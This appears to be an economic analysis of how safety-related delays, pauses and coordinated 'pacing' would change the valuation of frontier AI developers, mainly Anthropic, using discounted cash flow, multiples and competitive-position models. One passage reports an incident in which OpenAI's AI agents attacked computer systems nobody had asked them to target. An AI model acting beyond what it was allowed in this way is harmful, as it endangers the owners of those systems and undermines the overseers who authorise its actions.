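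With 4% growth, the same steps give $1,384 billion, or 93%. This would leave less than $100 billion for ten years of cash flow and the company's existing cash combined, but the existing cash alone exceeds that. Damodaran must therefore have used a lower growth rate, heavier reinvestment or some deduction for the chance of failure. The actual share is probably closer to four fifths, and could well be lower.

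Morningstar's estimate is higher. *Why Morningstar Thinks Anthropic Is Worth $1.7 Trillion* (Khan, 2026) presents $1.7 trillion as the base case, between a bull case and a bear case, and *Anthropic* (Khan, 2026) left the estimate unchanged on the first day of trading. Khan tells investors to watch how widely customers adopt the models, how capable the models are, and how much of the resulting value Anthropic can keep. Like the account of Damodaran's valuation, Morningstar's public summary doesn't state what share of the total is terminal value. That is a serious gap for anyone trying to price a delay, because a delay can affect two $1.7 trillion valuations quite differently if their cash flows arrive at different times.

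PitchBook instead started from the $965 billion valuation of May and estimated that justifying it would take revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers) of 40% to 50%. It put the second-quarter margin at about 44%, within that range. If the margin falls below 35%, its estimate of fair value drops by 70% to 81%. No plausible change in the long-run growth rate, g, reduces value that much. Lowering the example developer's g from 4% to 3% reduces its value by 12%. A thin margin does more harm because it shrinks every later cash flow. According to ION Analytics, margins might shrink if free or nearly free rivals such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama drive the price of AI towards zero while corporate customers cut their budgets.

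The next year or two matter almost as much. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) estimates the return for an investor who buys at a $2 trillion valuation, assuming that after next year Anthropic's revenue grows as fast as Alphabet's did in its best ten years from a similar size. If revenue next year is $82 billion, which extends the third quarter's slowdown, the investor earns 2.2% to 4.5% a year over the decade, less than a US government bond pays. If it is $193 billion, the return is 11.4% to 13.9% a year. Anthropic's own forecast reaches that level a year later, in 2028, so it falls somewhere between the two cases. Both cases use the same growth rates after next year, so the difference in returns comes entirely from next year's revenue, which a delay could change.

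### Why many analysts use multiples or options

Wang's sources said that most of the bankers and investors who priced Anthropic for its listing applied multiples to forecast revenue rather than building models like Damodaran's. Such multiples are common for fast-growing software companies without a settled profit margin, though using a forecast for two years ahead is less usual. For an established company, bankers and investors would use earnings, or EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), but Anthropic's current earnings reflect heavy spending on chips, training and staff that may take up a smaller part of revenue later.

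The multiples came from companies such as Palantir, which traded at 53 times its expected 2026 revenue, and SpaceX and Cloudflare, which both traded at 41.6 times. Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, revenue for the year will be about $50 billion. At 41.6 times revenue, Anthropic would be worth $2.1 trillion, close to what the backers hoped for in August. The offer price is about 30 times revenue.

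The comparison with SpaceX is partly circular, because SpaceX's price already includes an AI developer, xAI. If investors are too optimistic about AI, both prices are too high and the multiple still looks normal.

A valuation based on a multiple of 2028 revenue also depends on assumptions about the decades after 2028. At $1.5 trillion, Anthropic costs 7.7 times its forecast revenue for that year. An investor who requires 10% a year, and receives nothing in the meantime, needs the company to be worth about $1,815 billion in two years. Suppose that free cash flow in the following year is $49 billion, a quarter of 2028 revenue. The implied long-run growth rate is then 10% − 49 / 1,815, or 7.3%, far above the usual cap on long-run growth. The buyer is therefore assuming a long period of much faster growth followed by an ordinary rate, even though the multiple was meant to make such a forecast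 unnecessary.

Option methods account for the developer's freedom to decide later. Damodaran's teaching slides list them as a third approach, alongside DCF valuation and pricing by comparison, for assets whose cash flows depend on some event. Economics Online recommends them for valuing Anthropic and credits the theory to Stewart Myers, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, among others.

Suppose a developer can build a $100 billion data centre for its next model. The centre will be worth $300 billion if the model succeeds and $20 billion if it fails, with even odds. Its expected value is $160 billion, so building now has an expected gain of $60 billion. If the developer can first find out whether the model works, it will build only after a success, and the expected gain is half of $200 billion, or $100 billion. Ignoring the cost of waiting, the freedom to decide later is worth $40 billion.

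Greater uncertainty makes the freedom to decide later more valuable. If the possible outcomes are $320 billion and nothing, the average is still $160 billion and building now still gains $60 billion, but deciding later gains $110 billion. An ordinary DCF valuation that uses only the average outcome produces the same value in both cases. This is an argument for option methods when the company's lowest and highest revenue forecasts for 2036 differ by a factor of more than seven, as they do in Damodaran's valuation.

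The method still depends on a terminal value. The $300 billion in the example is the present value of decades of cash flow, which someone has to estimate using some r and g. The method also values only the choices the developer can still make. Anthropic has already committed to nearly $900 billion of spending, and to the extent that those contracts bind it, an analyst who values its freedom to stop is counting a choice the company no longer has.

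## Four ways a delay changes a company's value

Because most of a frontier developer's value lies more than ten years ahead, a safety-related delay can seem either cheap or ruinous.

### Two opposed arguments

Someone who thinks delay is cheap can reason like this:

1. Most of a developer's value comes from cash it will receive after year 10.
2. A safety-related delay lasts months and affects the cash of the next year or two.
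3. The later cash flows remain intact.
4. So the delay removes only a small part of the developer's value.

The market strategist Ed Yardeni holds a similar view. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) reports that he regards the AI industry's shortages of capital and electricity, and the political backlash against data centres, as "healthy for the durability of the AI boom". Investors with less money to invest choose projects more carefully, so companies are less likely to overbuild. This only indirectly supports the idea that a developer can cheaply hold back a model, because Yardeni is talking about limits on construction and expects the big cloud companies to keep spending.

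Someone who thinks delay is expensive starts from the same premise:

1. Most of a developer's value comes from cash it will receive after year 10.
2. That cash will go mainly to the developers that lead now.
3. A developer that delays while its rivals carry on loses its lead.
4. So a delay of a few months can remove a large part of the developer's value.

Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), supports the second premise. He writes that Anthropic's core plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this feedback has made AI advance drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. If progress keeps accelerating, a developer that stays six months behind in time will fall further behind in capability. However,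 the warning about rivals is weaker evidence than it looks, because a prospectus has to warn investors of almost anything that could go wrong.

Both arguments include the premise that the value lies far ahead, so that premise can't show which argument is right. They differ on what a delay does to the later cash flows. The third premise of the cheap-delay argument is ambiguous, because later cash flows that stay intact could arrive on their original dates or arrive in full but late. A one-year delay costs the example developer more than three times as much if the later cash flows arrive late as it does if the company misses only its year 5 cash.

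### Postponement

In a postponement, everything the company would have paid and received happens later by the same length of time. Call that length d, in years. The cash flow due in year t now arrives in year t + d, which reduces its present value by a factor of (1 + r)^d. The factor is the same for every cash flow, including those in the terminal value, so the fraction of the company's value lost is

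1 − 1 / (1 + r)^d

For one year at a 10% discount rate, this is 1 − 1 / 1.10, or 9.1%. The next table applies the formula to the example developer and to Anthropic at its offer price. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Postponement | Share of value lost | Example developer | Anthropic at $1,500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.4% | 43 | 35 |
| 6 months | 4.7% | 84 | 70 |
| 1 year | 9.1% | 165 | 136 |
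| 2 years | 17.4% | 314 | 260 |

Neither the long-run growth rate g nor the terminal share appears in the formula. Waiting one more year takes 9.1% off the present value of any sum, whenever it is due. A high terminal share therefore does not reduce shareholders' loss from a postponement. A company that expected all its cash within three years would lose the same 9.1% from a one-year postponement as one that expected most of it after year 10.

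Amodei argues that if the leading developers slowed down together, they would gain time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That could be true, but their shareholders would still lose money from the delay. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If all of a company's cash flows arrived that much later, the company would lose 9.1% to 17.4% of its value. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because Amodei's proposal doesn't halt training and the developers could keep selling their existing models.

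A slowdown across the whole industry might also lower r. Ma reports that Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, expects slower construction of data centres to ease inflation and some of the upward pressure on long-term interest rates. If this reduced the example developer's discount rate from 10% to 9.6%, it would offset almost all the cost of a one-year delay. A slowdown by one developer could hardly have this effect.

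### Missed cash flows

A company can also lose the cash from some period but receive every later cash flow on time and in full. Its loss is then the present value of the missing cash. If the example developer misses the $80 billion due in year 5, it loses 80 / 1.10^5, or about $50 billion, which is 2.7% of its value.

The cost depends on which year the company misses. Missing year 4 costs 1.5% of the company's value, and missing year 9, the most expensive year, costs 4.6%. Missing year 3 costs nothing, because the developer only breaks even then. Missing year 1 would seem to raise the company's value by $36 billion by avoiding that year's net spending, but that spending pays for the later products, so a company that skipped it could not expect to return to its former path.

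A simple formula applies to a company whose cash flow already grows steadily at g. If next year's cash flow is C, the company is worth C / (r − g) and the cash flow itself is worth C / (1 + r) today. Missing it therefore costs a fraction

(r − g) / (1 + r)

of the company's value, which is close to r − g. At 10% and 4%, the exact figure is 5.5%. Such a company pays out about 6% of its value each year, so missing one payout costs it roughly that much. The example developer loses only 2.7% from missing year 5 because most of its value comes from years when it earns far more.

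### Lost position

If a delay lets rivals win customers for good, the developer receives a smaller share of the market's cash flows in every later year. If it loses a fraction k of the cash flows it expected from year m onwards, the cost is k times their present value.

For the example developer, the cash flows from year 4 onwards are worth $1,870 billion today. That is more than the value of the whole company, which also includes the losses of the first two years. A permanent 5% reduction from year 4 costs $94 billion, or 5.2% of the company's value. The 5% applies to the developer's own cash flows, so a developer with 30% of the market's cash flows would fall to 28.5%, not 25%.

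Small permanent losses can add up to a large one. Losing 2.7% of its cash flow every year from year 4 would cost the example developer as much as losing all of its cash flow in year 5. Losing 8.8% would cost as much as a one-year postponement.

The length of the delay does not appear in this calculation. A developer could lose its position in a three-week delay if a competitor signed up its main customers in that time, but might keep it through a year's delay if every rival waited too. k therefore depends on how customers and rivals respond, and a valuation model cannot determine it.

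### Lost growth

A delay might also slow the growth of cash flows afterwards. If the example developer's long-run growth rate falls from 4% to 3%, its value falls by $212 billion, or 11.7%. This is the largest loss of the four cases, although cash flows in the first ten years do not change.

For a company that already grows steadily, lowering g by a small amount Δ changes its value from C / (r − g) to C / (r − g + Δ). The fraction lost is

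Δ / (r − g + Δ)

When r is 10% and g is 4%, lowering growth by one percentage point reduces the value by 1/7, or 14.3%. The example developer loses a smaller share because the change affects only its terminal value.

Even 11.7% is probably too high for any delay lasting months, partly because it assumes that growth needs no investment. The loss falls to about 7% if new investment earns 20% a year, and to zero if it earns only the 10% that investors require.

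The calculation also assumes that growth stays lower forever, which a pause of a few months seems unlikely to cause. Suppose instead that the example developer grows at 3% from year 11 to year 20 and at 4% after that. The cost is then 5.6%, even if growth needs no investment. After year 20, cash flow is permanently 9% smaller than it would have been, so the temporary loss of growth amounts to a lost position.

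### How long-run growth changes the cost

The next table shows what each case costs the example developer at three long-run growth rates. The discount rate is 10% throughout, and the amounts in brackets are in billions of dollars.

| | g = 3% | g = 4% | g = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything postponed by one year | 9.1% (145) | 9.1% (165) | 9.1% (191) |
| Year 5 cash missed | 3.1% (50) | 2.7% (50) | 2.4% (50) |
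| 5% of cash flows lost from year 4 | 5.2% (83) | 5.2% (94) | 5.1% (108) |
| Long-run growth one point lower | 10.0% (159) | 11.7% (212) | 14.1% (297) |

When long-run growth is higher, missed cash flows cost a smaller share of the company's value, and lost growth costs more. The year 5 cash is worth $50 billion whatever happens after year 10, so it is a smaller part of a more valuable company. Lost growth costs more because a higher g narrows the gap between r and g.

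An investor who is very optimistic about Anthropic's distant future should therefore worry less than a pessimist about one poor year, which would take away a smaller percentage of the company's value, and more about anything that might slow growth afterwards. Anyone who argues that delay is cheap because rapid growth is expected is assuming that the delay does not affect that growth.

The growth rate g changes the dollar cost of a postponement but not the percentage of the company's value lost. Suppose a steadily growing company postpones everything by a year. It misses one year's cash and stays one year of growth behind its old path forever. Missing the year costs (r − g) / (1 + r) of its value, and being behind costs another g / (1 + r). With r at 10%, the two losses are 5.5% and 3.6% when g is 4%, and about 4.5% each when g is 5%. Faster growth reduces the first loss and increases the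 second by the same amount, so the total is always r / (1 + r), or 9.1%.

### What the company earns and spends while it waits

A developer doesn't stop selling during a delay, and it doesn't stop paying its bills. The postponement formula ignores both. Suppose that the company's free cash flow during a one-year wait is C, and that its original stream of cash flows, worth V, starts a year late. Its value becomes (C + V) / (1 + r), so the cost of the delay is

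(r × V − C) / (1 + r)

If the example developer spends $40 billion more than it takes in during the waiting year, the delay costs $201 billion, or 11.1% of its value. If it has a surplus of $40 billion, the cost falls to $128 billion, or 7.1%. The delay would cost nothing only if the surplus reached r × V, about $181 billion, which is the return its shareholders require for the year.

During a delay, existing models would supply most of the income. O'Connell (2026) argues in *Enterprises Don't Refresh Tech Every Six Weeks* that AI valuations assume companies replace their technology much faster than they do. Slow replacement hurts a developer that needs quick sales of each new model, but it also reduces the revenue lost by releasing a model a few weeks late.

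However, many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic has been trying to move customers to multi-year contracts with minimum payments, but at the end of June it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Existing revenue is therefore much safer in a coordinated delay, when rivals have nothing newer to offer either, than in a unilateral one.

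### Computing contracts and ageing hardware

Anthropic can't cut its bills nearly as easily as its customers can cut their spending. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives a slightly higher total than the company's earlier filing. Of that total, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

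*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) explains that at least $276.2 billion of the total is minimum spending with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Spread evenly over each contract, this is about $34 billion a year, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than the Google and Amazon minimums, it must pay the difference, with some exceptions (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). Anthropic can end any of the three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it, though it can also cancel the parts of the Microsoft contract that cover capacity Microsoft never delivered.

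Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are more flexible. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month and that either company could leave with 90 days' notice. The companies have since enlarged the deal. Zinner expects payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, and the right to leave on 90 days' notice starts only after initial periods that end in January and March 2027.

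Once those periods end, Anthropic could give notice on the first day of a year-long delay and pay roughly $9 billion instead of $37 billion. But SpaceX's developer, xAI, could then use the same chips. Anthropic would also have to find new capacity when the delay ended, in a market where capacity has been scarce.

The waiting-year formula gives a rough idea of how much the computing commitments matter. If Anthropic's sales stayed at their third-quarter level for a year, they would total $68 billion. The commitments would take $70.7 billion, and other operating costs, excluding the non-cash charge for employees' donations, run at about $23 billion a year, leaving a shortfall of about $25 billion. At the offer price, a one-year postponement would then cost $159 billion instead of $136 billion. Flat sales are a pessimistic assumption for a company growing as fast as Anthropic, but possible if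 a developer stops improving its models while its rivals continue.

Fixed costs also make a lost position more expensive. Suppose a company has $100 of revenue and $70 of fixed costs, leaving $30. If it loses 5% of its revenue, it has $25 left, so its cash flow falls by 17%. The company can reduce these costs as its contracts expire, but several of Anthropic's contracts run until 2033 or later.

Hardware also loses value during a delay. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes $125.2 billion in rent over five-year leases for data centres it plans to run through partners. If the chips in these data centres stood idle for a year, Anthropic would lose a fifth of the time it is paying for, worth about $25 billion. It would then have to do the postponed work on older machines or pay for another year at the end.

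Few developers would let chips stand idle, since they could use them to serve customers or to do the safety research that the delay is meant to allow. A developer that has not yet ordered its chips can save money by waiting, because next year's chips will probably do more work per dollar.

### Raising money during the wait

A company that runs short of cash during a delay has to borrow or sell shares. Selling shares at a fair price costs existing shareholders nothing, because the company receives cash equal to the value of the stake they give up. They lose money when the company has to sell shares for less than they are worth.

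Rolfes (2026) reports in *OpenAI*, a study of the company's postponed stock market listing, that OpenAI expects its operations to use $63 billion of cash in 2027. Suppose OpenAI is really worth $1.25 trillion but has to raise that $63 billion from investors who, worried by a safety delay, value it at 20% less. The new shareholders would receive shares worth about $78 billion for their $63 billion. The $15 billion difference, 1.2% of the company's value, would come from the existing shareholders. Borrowing avoids this transfer but adds interest payments to a business that already spends more than it earns.

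Anthropic is in a stronger position. Its cash and short-term investments at the end of September, plus the money from its listing and private placement, would cover the $70.7 billion of commitments due within a year more than three times over. EconoTimes reports that Amodei plans the company's commitments around a scenario near the 10th percentile of possible growth, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected.

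One of Anthropic's sources of further funding could fail during a delay, though. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion on request until December 2030, but Zinner explains that part of this depends on Anthropic meeting targets for its revenue over the previous twelve months. Anthropic has met such targets so far. If a delay made it miss one, Google could postpone the payment when Anthropic needed it.

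### Which real delays resemble which case

Testing a finished model for a few more weeks usually comes closest to missed cash flows, because customers keep using the old model and work on the next one can continue. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026. If a three-month delay had eliminated that increase and the company had then caught up, the loss would have been less than 0.4% of the value at the offer price, before counting any savings. If the company had never caught up and everything afterwards had also come three months late, the loss would have been 2.4%. Releasing the model to trusted customers first would reduce either loss.

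A coordinated slowdown in training looks more like a postponement. Future products arrive late, but no participant gains on the others. Amodei's proposal that developers in democratic countries limit the rate of progress together is one example, though participants would also lose some position if developers elsewhere did not take part.

A developer that slows its training alone delays its later products and also risks losing its competitive position. If all of the example developer's cash flows arrive six months late, and are also 5% smaller once it starts to earn a surplus, it loses $173 billion, or 9.6% of its value. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other developers do not, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

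Anthropic chief Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. These sacrifices can reduce the company's value by very different amounts. If the customers come back, the company loses only the missed revenue, but losing its lead could reduce every later cash flow.

The same essay proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without humans setting the pace. A limit that lasted for years could cause lost growth, since every developer it covered would improve its products more slowly. If the industry caught up to where it would have been after the limit ended, the cost would be closer to that of missed cash flows.

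When a developer delays alone, even a slight loss of position can matter more than the wait. Postponing everything by three months costs the example developer 2.4% of its value. Losing 2.3% of its cash flows from year 4 onwards would cost it another 2.4%.

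## Whether a delayed developer loses its place

The cost of a lost position depends heavily on how long the loss lasts. Suppose a delay cuts the example developer's cash flow by 10% in year 4, its first year with a surplus. The company loses 10.3% of its value if every later cash flow is also 10% lower, but much less if it gradually recovers.

| Part of the shortfall that remains after each further year | Loss ($ billion) | Share of the company's value |
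|---|---|---|
| 100% | 187 | 10.3% |
| 90% | 57 | 3.2% |
| 80% | 30 | 1.6% |
| 50% | 9 | 0.5% |

Even a shortfall that shrinks by only a tenth each year costs less than a third as much as a permanent one. So how soon a delayed developer could win back customers matters at least as much as how many it would lose.

### How long a technical lead lasts

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are among the cheapest substitutes for a frontier developer's products. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days before each major open-weight model's release a publicly available closed model had first matched its score on a common index. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on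 1 December.

The gap depends on the skill. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, finds a longer lag in cybersecurity. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the lag by the length of tasks that models can complete. It puts open models 4.4 months behind, with closed models able to handle tasks 1.74 times as long. It also estimates that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Raschka's later figures don't show whether open models are catching up, since Kimi K3.1 Pro had the shortest lag of his five examples and Ergo the longest.

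These substitutes now matter commercially. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) says that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, but that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

Leads among the closed developers can be shorter still. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI but warned that the lead "could be fleeting". Over the summer, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals' in practical quality. By 3 December, its Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the index Raschka uses. The summer assessment rests on users' impressions and the December ranking on test scores, so they are not strictly comparable, but they suggest a developer can lose the lead and regain it within six months.

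### How quickly customers leave and return

Consumers switch readily. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) reports on a working paper that uses card payments by 174 million people. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each kept 20% to 45% of their paying subscribers over a year. Companies that sell software to businesses typically keep about 91% of their revenue from existing customers, though the two kinds of customer are not directly comparable. If a provider kept 45% every year, 9% of today's subscribers would remain after three years.

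The same paper finds that switching between providers spikes around major model releases, and that consumers are much less loyal to any one provider than to AI itself. A developer that delays a release therefore loses subscribers to rivals' new models, but can try to win them back with its own next release. Rapid switching makes the initial loss of subscribers larger but less likely to last.

Some business customers are harder for rivals to win away. *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (Rolfes, 2026) distinguishes customers who buy tokens (the units of text that models process) from those who build an AI agent permanently into their systems. Token buyers can leave whenever a rival cuts its prices, but customers with built-in agents depend on administrative tools and audit trails that a company cannot replace every quarter.

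The payment company Ramp tracks what American businesses spend on AI. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that in October 44.8% of Ramp's business customers paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. SpaceX's AI business had 6.3%, up 2.2 percentage points from a month earlier, so a late entrant can gain customers quickly. He also finds that 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue on Ramp, and that these businesses are similar to one another. If they all preferred the same rival model, a delayed developer could lose a large part of its revenue at once.

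### Anthropic's slower third quarter

The third quarter of 2026 gives some idea of how falling behind affects a developer's revenue. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, estimates that Anthropic's monthly revenue hardly grew after July. Mowshowitz thinks weaker models contributed to the slowdown, because people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and he found OpenAI's Astra impressive. Blodget suggests that Anthropic may have been unable to keep up with demand, or that customers were moving some of their work to cheaper Chinese models.

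SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) puts more weight on prices. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue fell $1.44 billion short of matching the second quarter's increase. The $600 million that Anthropic attributes to price cuts and discounts accounts for about two fifths of this gap. Summer holidays explain little, since SaaStr calculates that they would have had to reduce spending two and a half times as much as Christmas does. Price and quality are hard to separate, though, because a developer with a clear lead has less need to cut its prices.

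Customers' use of Claude recovered quickly, but spending recovered much less. CFi.CN's *Anthropic缓存降价拖累增速 企业份额反超OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an analysts' note, reports that customers used 1.5 to 1.8 times as many tokens a day in October as in the third quarter. In Kharazian's data, businesses spent 0.5% more on Anthropic's tokens in October than in September.

If Anthropic made up the whole gap after one quarter, it would lose $1.44 billion of revenue, less than 0.1% of its value at the offer price. If it never caught up and all its later cash flows were 7.8% smaller, in proportion to the gap, it would lose about $117 billion of value. The figures up to October are compatible with any loss between these two.

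### Three delays in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release and gave selected organisations access through a programme called Glasswing. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations on 2 June, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic then expected that many other developers might have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. The Decoder identifies Claude Fable 5 as the first public model in the Mythos class, and Raschka's day count dates its release to 9 June, so the public waited about two months.

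Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled in the second quarter. If the delay had pushed back all of its later cash flows by two months, it would have cost 1.6% of the company's value, or $24 billion at the offer price. The actual cost was probably much lower, because Anthropic kept selling its other models and could continue its research. A leader can hold back its best model at little cost only while no rival has one as good. By 4 November, an open-weight model had overtaken Fable 5 on Raschka's index, about a month before Anthropic's 6-to-12-month range began, and two months is a considerable part of a lead that short.

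The second delay was forced on Anthropic by US government action, which interrupted Fable 5 in June, soon after its launch. By August Mozilla was comparing the model's published price with those of its rivals, which suggests that the interruption lasted less than three months. According to SaaStr, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose 38%, from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. Customers could still use Opus 4.8, which Rolfes considered the best model for the money in July. Growth slowed sharply in the following two months, but too many other things changed around the time of the interruption to tell how much it contributed.

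In July OpenAI paused training after a security incident in which its AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Rolfes put OpenAI's annualised revenue at roughly $30 billion that month. *Anthropic营收增速下滑，AI股遭抛售，市场重新审视增长与资本开支* (吕, 2026) puts it at about $50 billion by the end of September, though the market had hoped for nearly $70 billion. *AI to ROI News & Analysis* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports revenue of $10 billion for the quarter and enormous losses. In September the share of Ramp's business customers paying OpenAI rose by 1.1 percentage points, while the share paying Anthropic rose by a quarter of a point.

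OpenAI gained ground on its main rival in the quarter when it paused training. The pause may still hurt its business, because a pause in training affects later products, and the commercial effect may not appear until 2027.

### Whether self-improvement makes a lead permanent

Past leads may be a poor guide to future ones if AI systems learn to design and train their own successors. The developer with the best model would then improve its models fastest, and its lead could grow until no rival could catch up. Anthropic has warned that it would lose to its rivals without such self-improvement. If that is right, even a short delay at the wrong moment could destroy much of a developer's terminal value.

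A six-month delay leaves a developer further behind in capability when progress is faster. Suppose two developers follow the same path six months apart, and capability is measured by a quantity that keeps doubling, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. If capability doubles once a year, the leader's models are 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. They are 4 times as capable if it doubles every three months, and 64 times if it doubles every month.

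A leader with 64 times the capability might not earn 64 times the revenue, because customers whose work both models can do will choose the cheaper one. In six months, the follower will be able to do whatever the leader does now. The leader keeps its advantage only if it uses those months to secure something the follower cannot take later, such as long contracts or most of the available chips, or if its progress speeds up so much that the follower falls more than six months behind.

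Followers have so far kept up. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November, after the acceleration that Amodei describes, yet it lagged by less than its predecessor did. But Raschka compares only public models, and he notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. A developer that kept its best model for its own research could have a much longer lead than his figures show.

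Shared limits on computing also restrain a leader. A developer whose model suggests better experiments still needs chips to run them. Rolfes estimates that buyers have already claimed about 98% of the supply of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and that advanced chip packaging and the power available to data centres are at about 95% of capacity. These limits favour whoever already has the most chips, who may not have the best model. Kharazian credits SpaceX's AI business with an "immense compute advantage", although few businesses pay for its models yet. A developer with long-term computing contracts keeps its capacity during a delay, which makes it easier to recover.

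Catching up should also cost less than leading, because a follower knows which methods worked and can skip many failed experiments. Mozilla's faster doubling time for open models fits this explanation. Followers would lose this advantage if the leader stopped publishing its methods or selling its best models, since they would then have less to learn from.

None of these replies rules out a permanent lead, and even a small probability of one matters. If there is a 10% chance that a six-month unilateral delay costs the company half its value, the expected loss is 5%, slightly more than the 4.7% that shareholders lose from a six-month postponement.

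### Delaying alone and delaying together

Suppose two developers, A and B, both have the example developer's cash flows. Each can continue at full speed or postpone everything by six months. A developer that delays alone also loses 5% of its cash flows from the first year with a surplus, and its rival gains them. The table gives A's value, then B's, in billions of dollars.

| | B continues | B delays |
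|---|---|---|
| **A continues** | 1,809 and 1,809 | 1,903 and 1,636 |
| **A delays** | 1,636 and 1,903 | 1,725 and 1,725 |

A delay costs a developer $173 billion if it waits alone and $84 billion if both developers wait, so coordination cuts the cost by about half. Developers would still be tempted to continue, because A's shareholders are $178 billion better off if A continues while B delays than if both delay.

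Both companies in the table are worth more when both continue than when both delay, so the payoffs do not yet form a prisoner's dilemma, as the race between AI developers is often described. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. The table leaves out any reduction in risk from a joint delay. That reduction would have to be worth more than $84 billion to each developer before their shareholders preferred the delay to the race.

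How much coordination matters also depends on how long leads last. If half of the 5% shortfall disappeared each year, delaying alone would cost $88 billion, hardly more than delaying together. Executives who say they can slow down only if everyone does are assuming that lost customers are hard to win back.

### Proposals for a shared pace

Anthropic has moved towards that position during 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it should have in place as its models become more capable. In February, the company removed its commitment to stop training unilaterally if those safeguards were not ready. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would support a pause only if several well-resourced developers in more than one country stopped under the same conditions.

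The phrase "pacing the frontier" comes from a statement published in July 2026, and Amodei used it for his own proposal in September. By pacing he means that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outside evaluators confirm this. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like an employee's.
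2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators, without waiting for its rivals.

In his November essay, Amodei argues that staying ahead can help safety because a leading company has more influence on how carefully its rivals behave, although being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The argument may be right, but it is also convenient for Anthropic's shareholders, and it leaves unclear when a company should give up its lead.

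The essay proposes a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a developer can use a significantly better model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effects with a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The table gives his median estimates, which he describes as highly uncertain.

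| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The second delay is longer than the waiting period because every new generation of models has to wait. If all of Anthropic's cash flows arrived four weeks late, the company would lose 0.7% of its value, or $11 billion at the offer price. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would cost it 2.7% to 3.9%, or $41 billion to $58 billion. Neither estimate includes any loss of competitive position, which is a greater danger if the wait is voluntary because Anthropic's rivals would not have to wait.

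Lifland wants a much longer slowdown. He doubts that developers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. He would pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he would have the United States continue as slowly as it could without losing to China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because it would postpone AI's benefits and might let authoritarian states build the technology first.

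Other critics think Amodei already goes too far. He acknowledges that his support for regulation has brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules for its own benefit. The charge of regulatory capture has some economic basis, because a limit on new models would protect the developers that lead when it takes effect, especially if smaller companies found it harder to comply.

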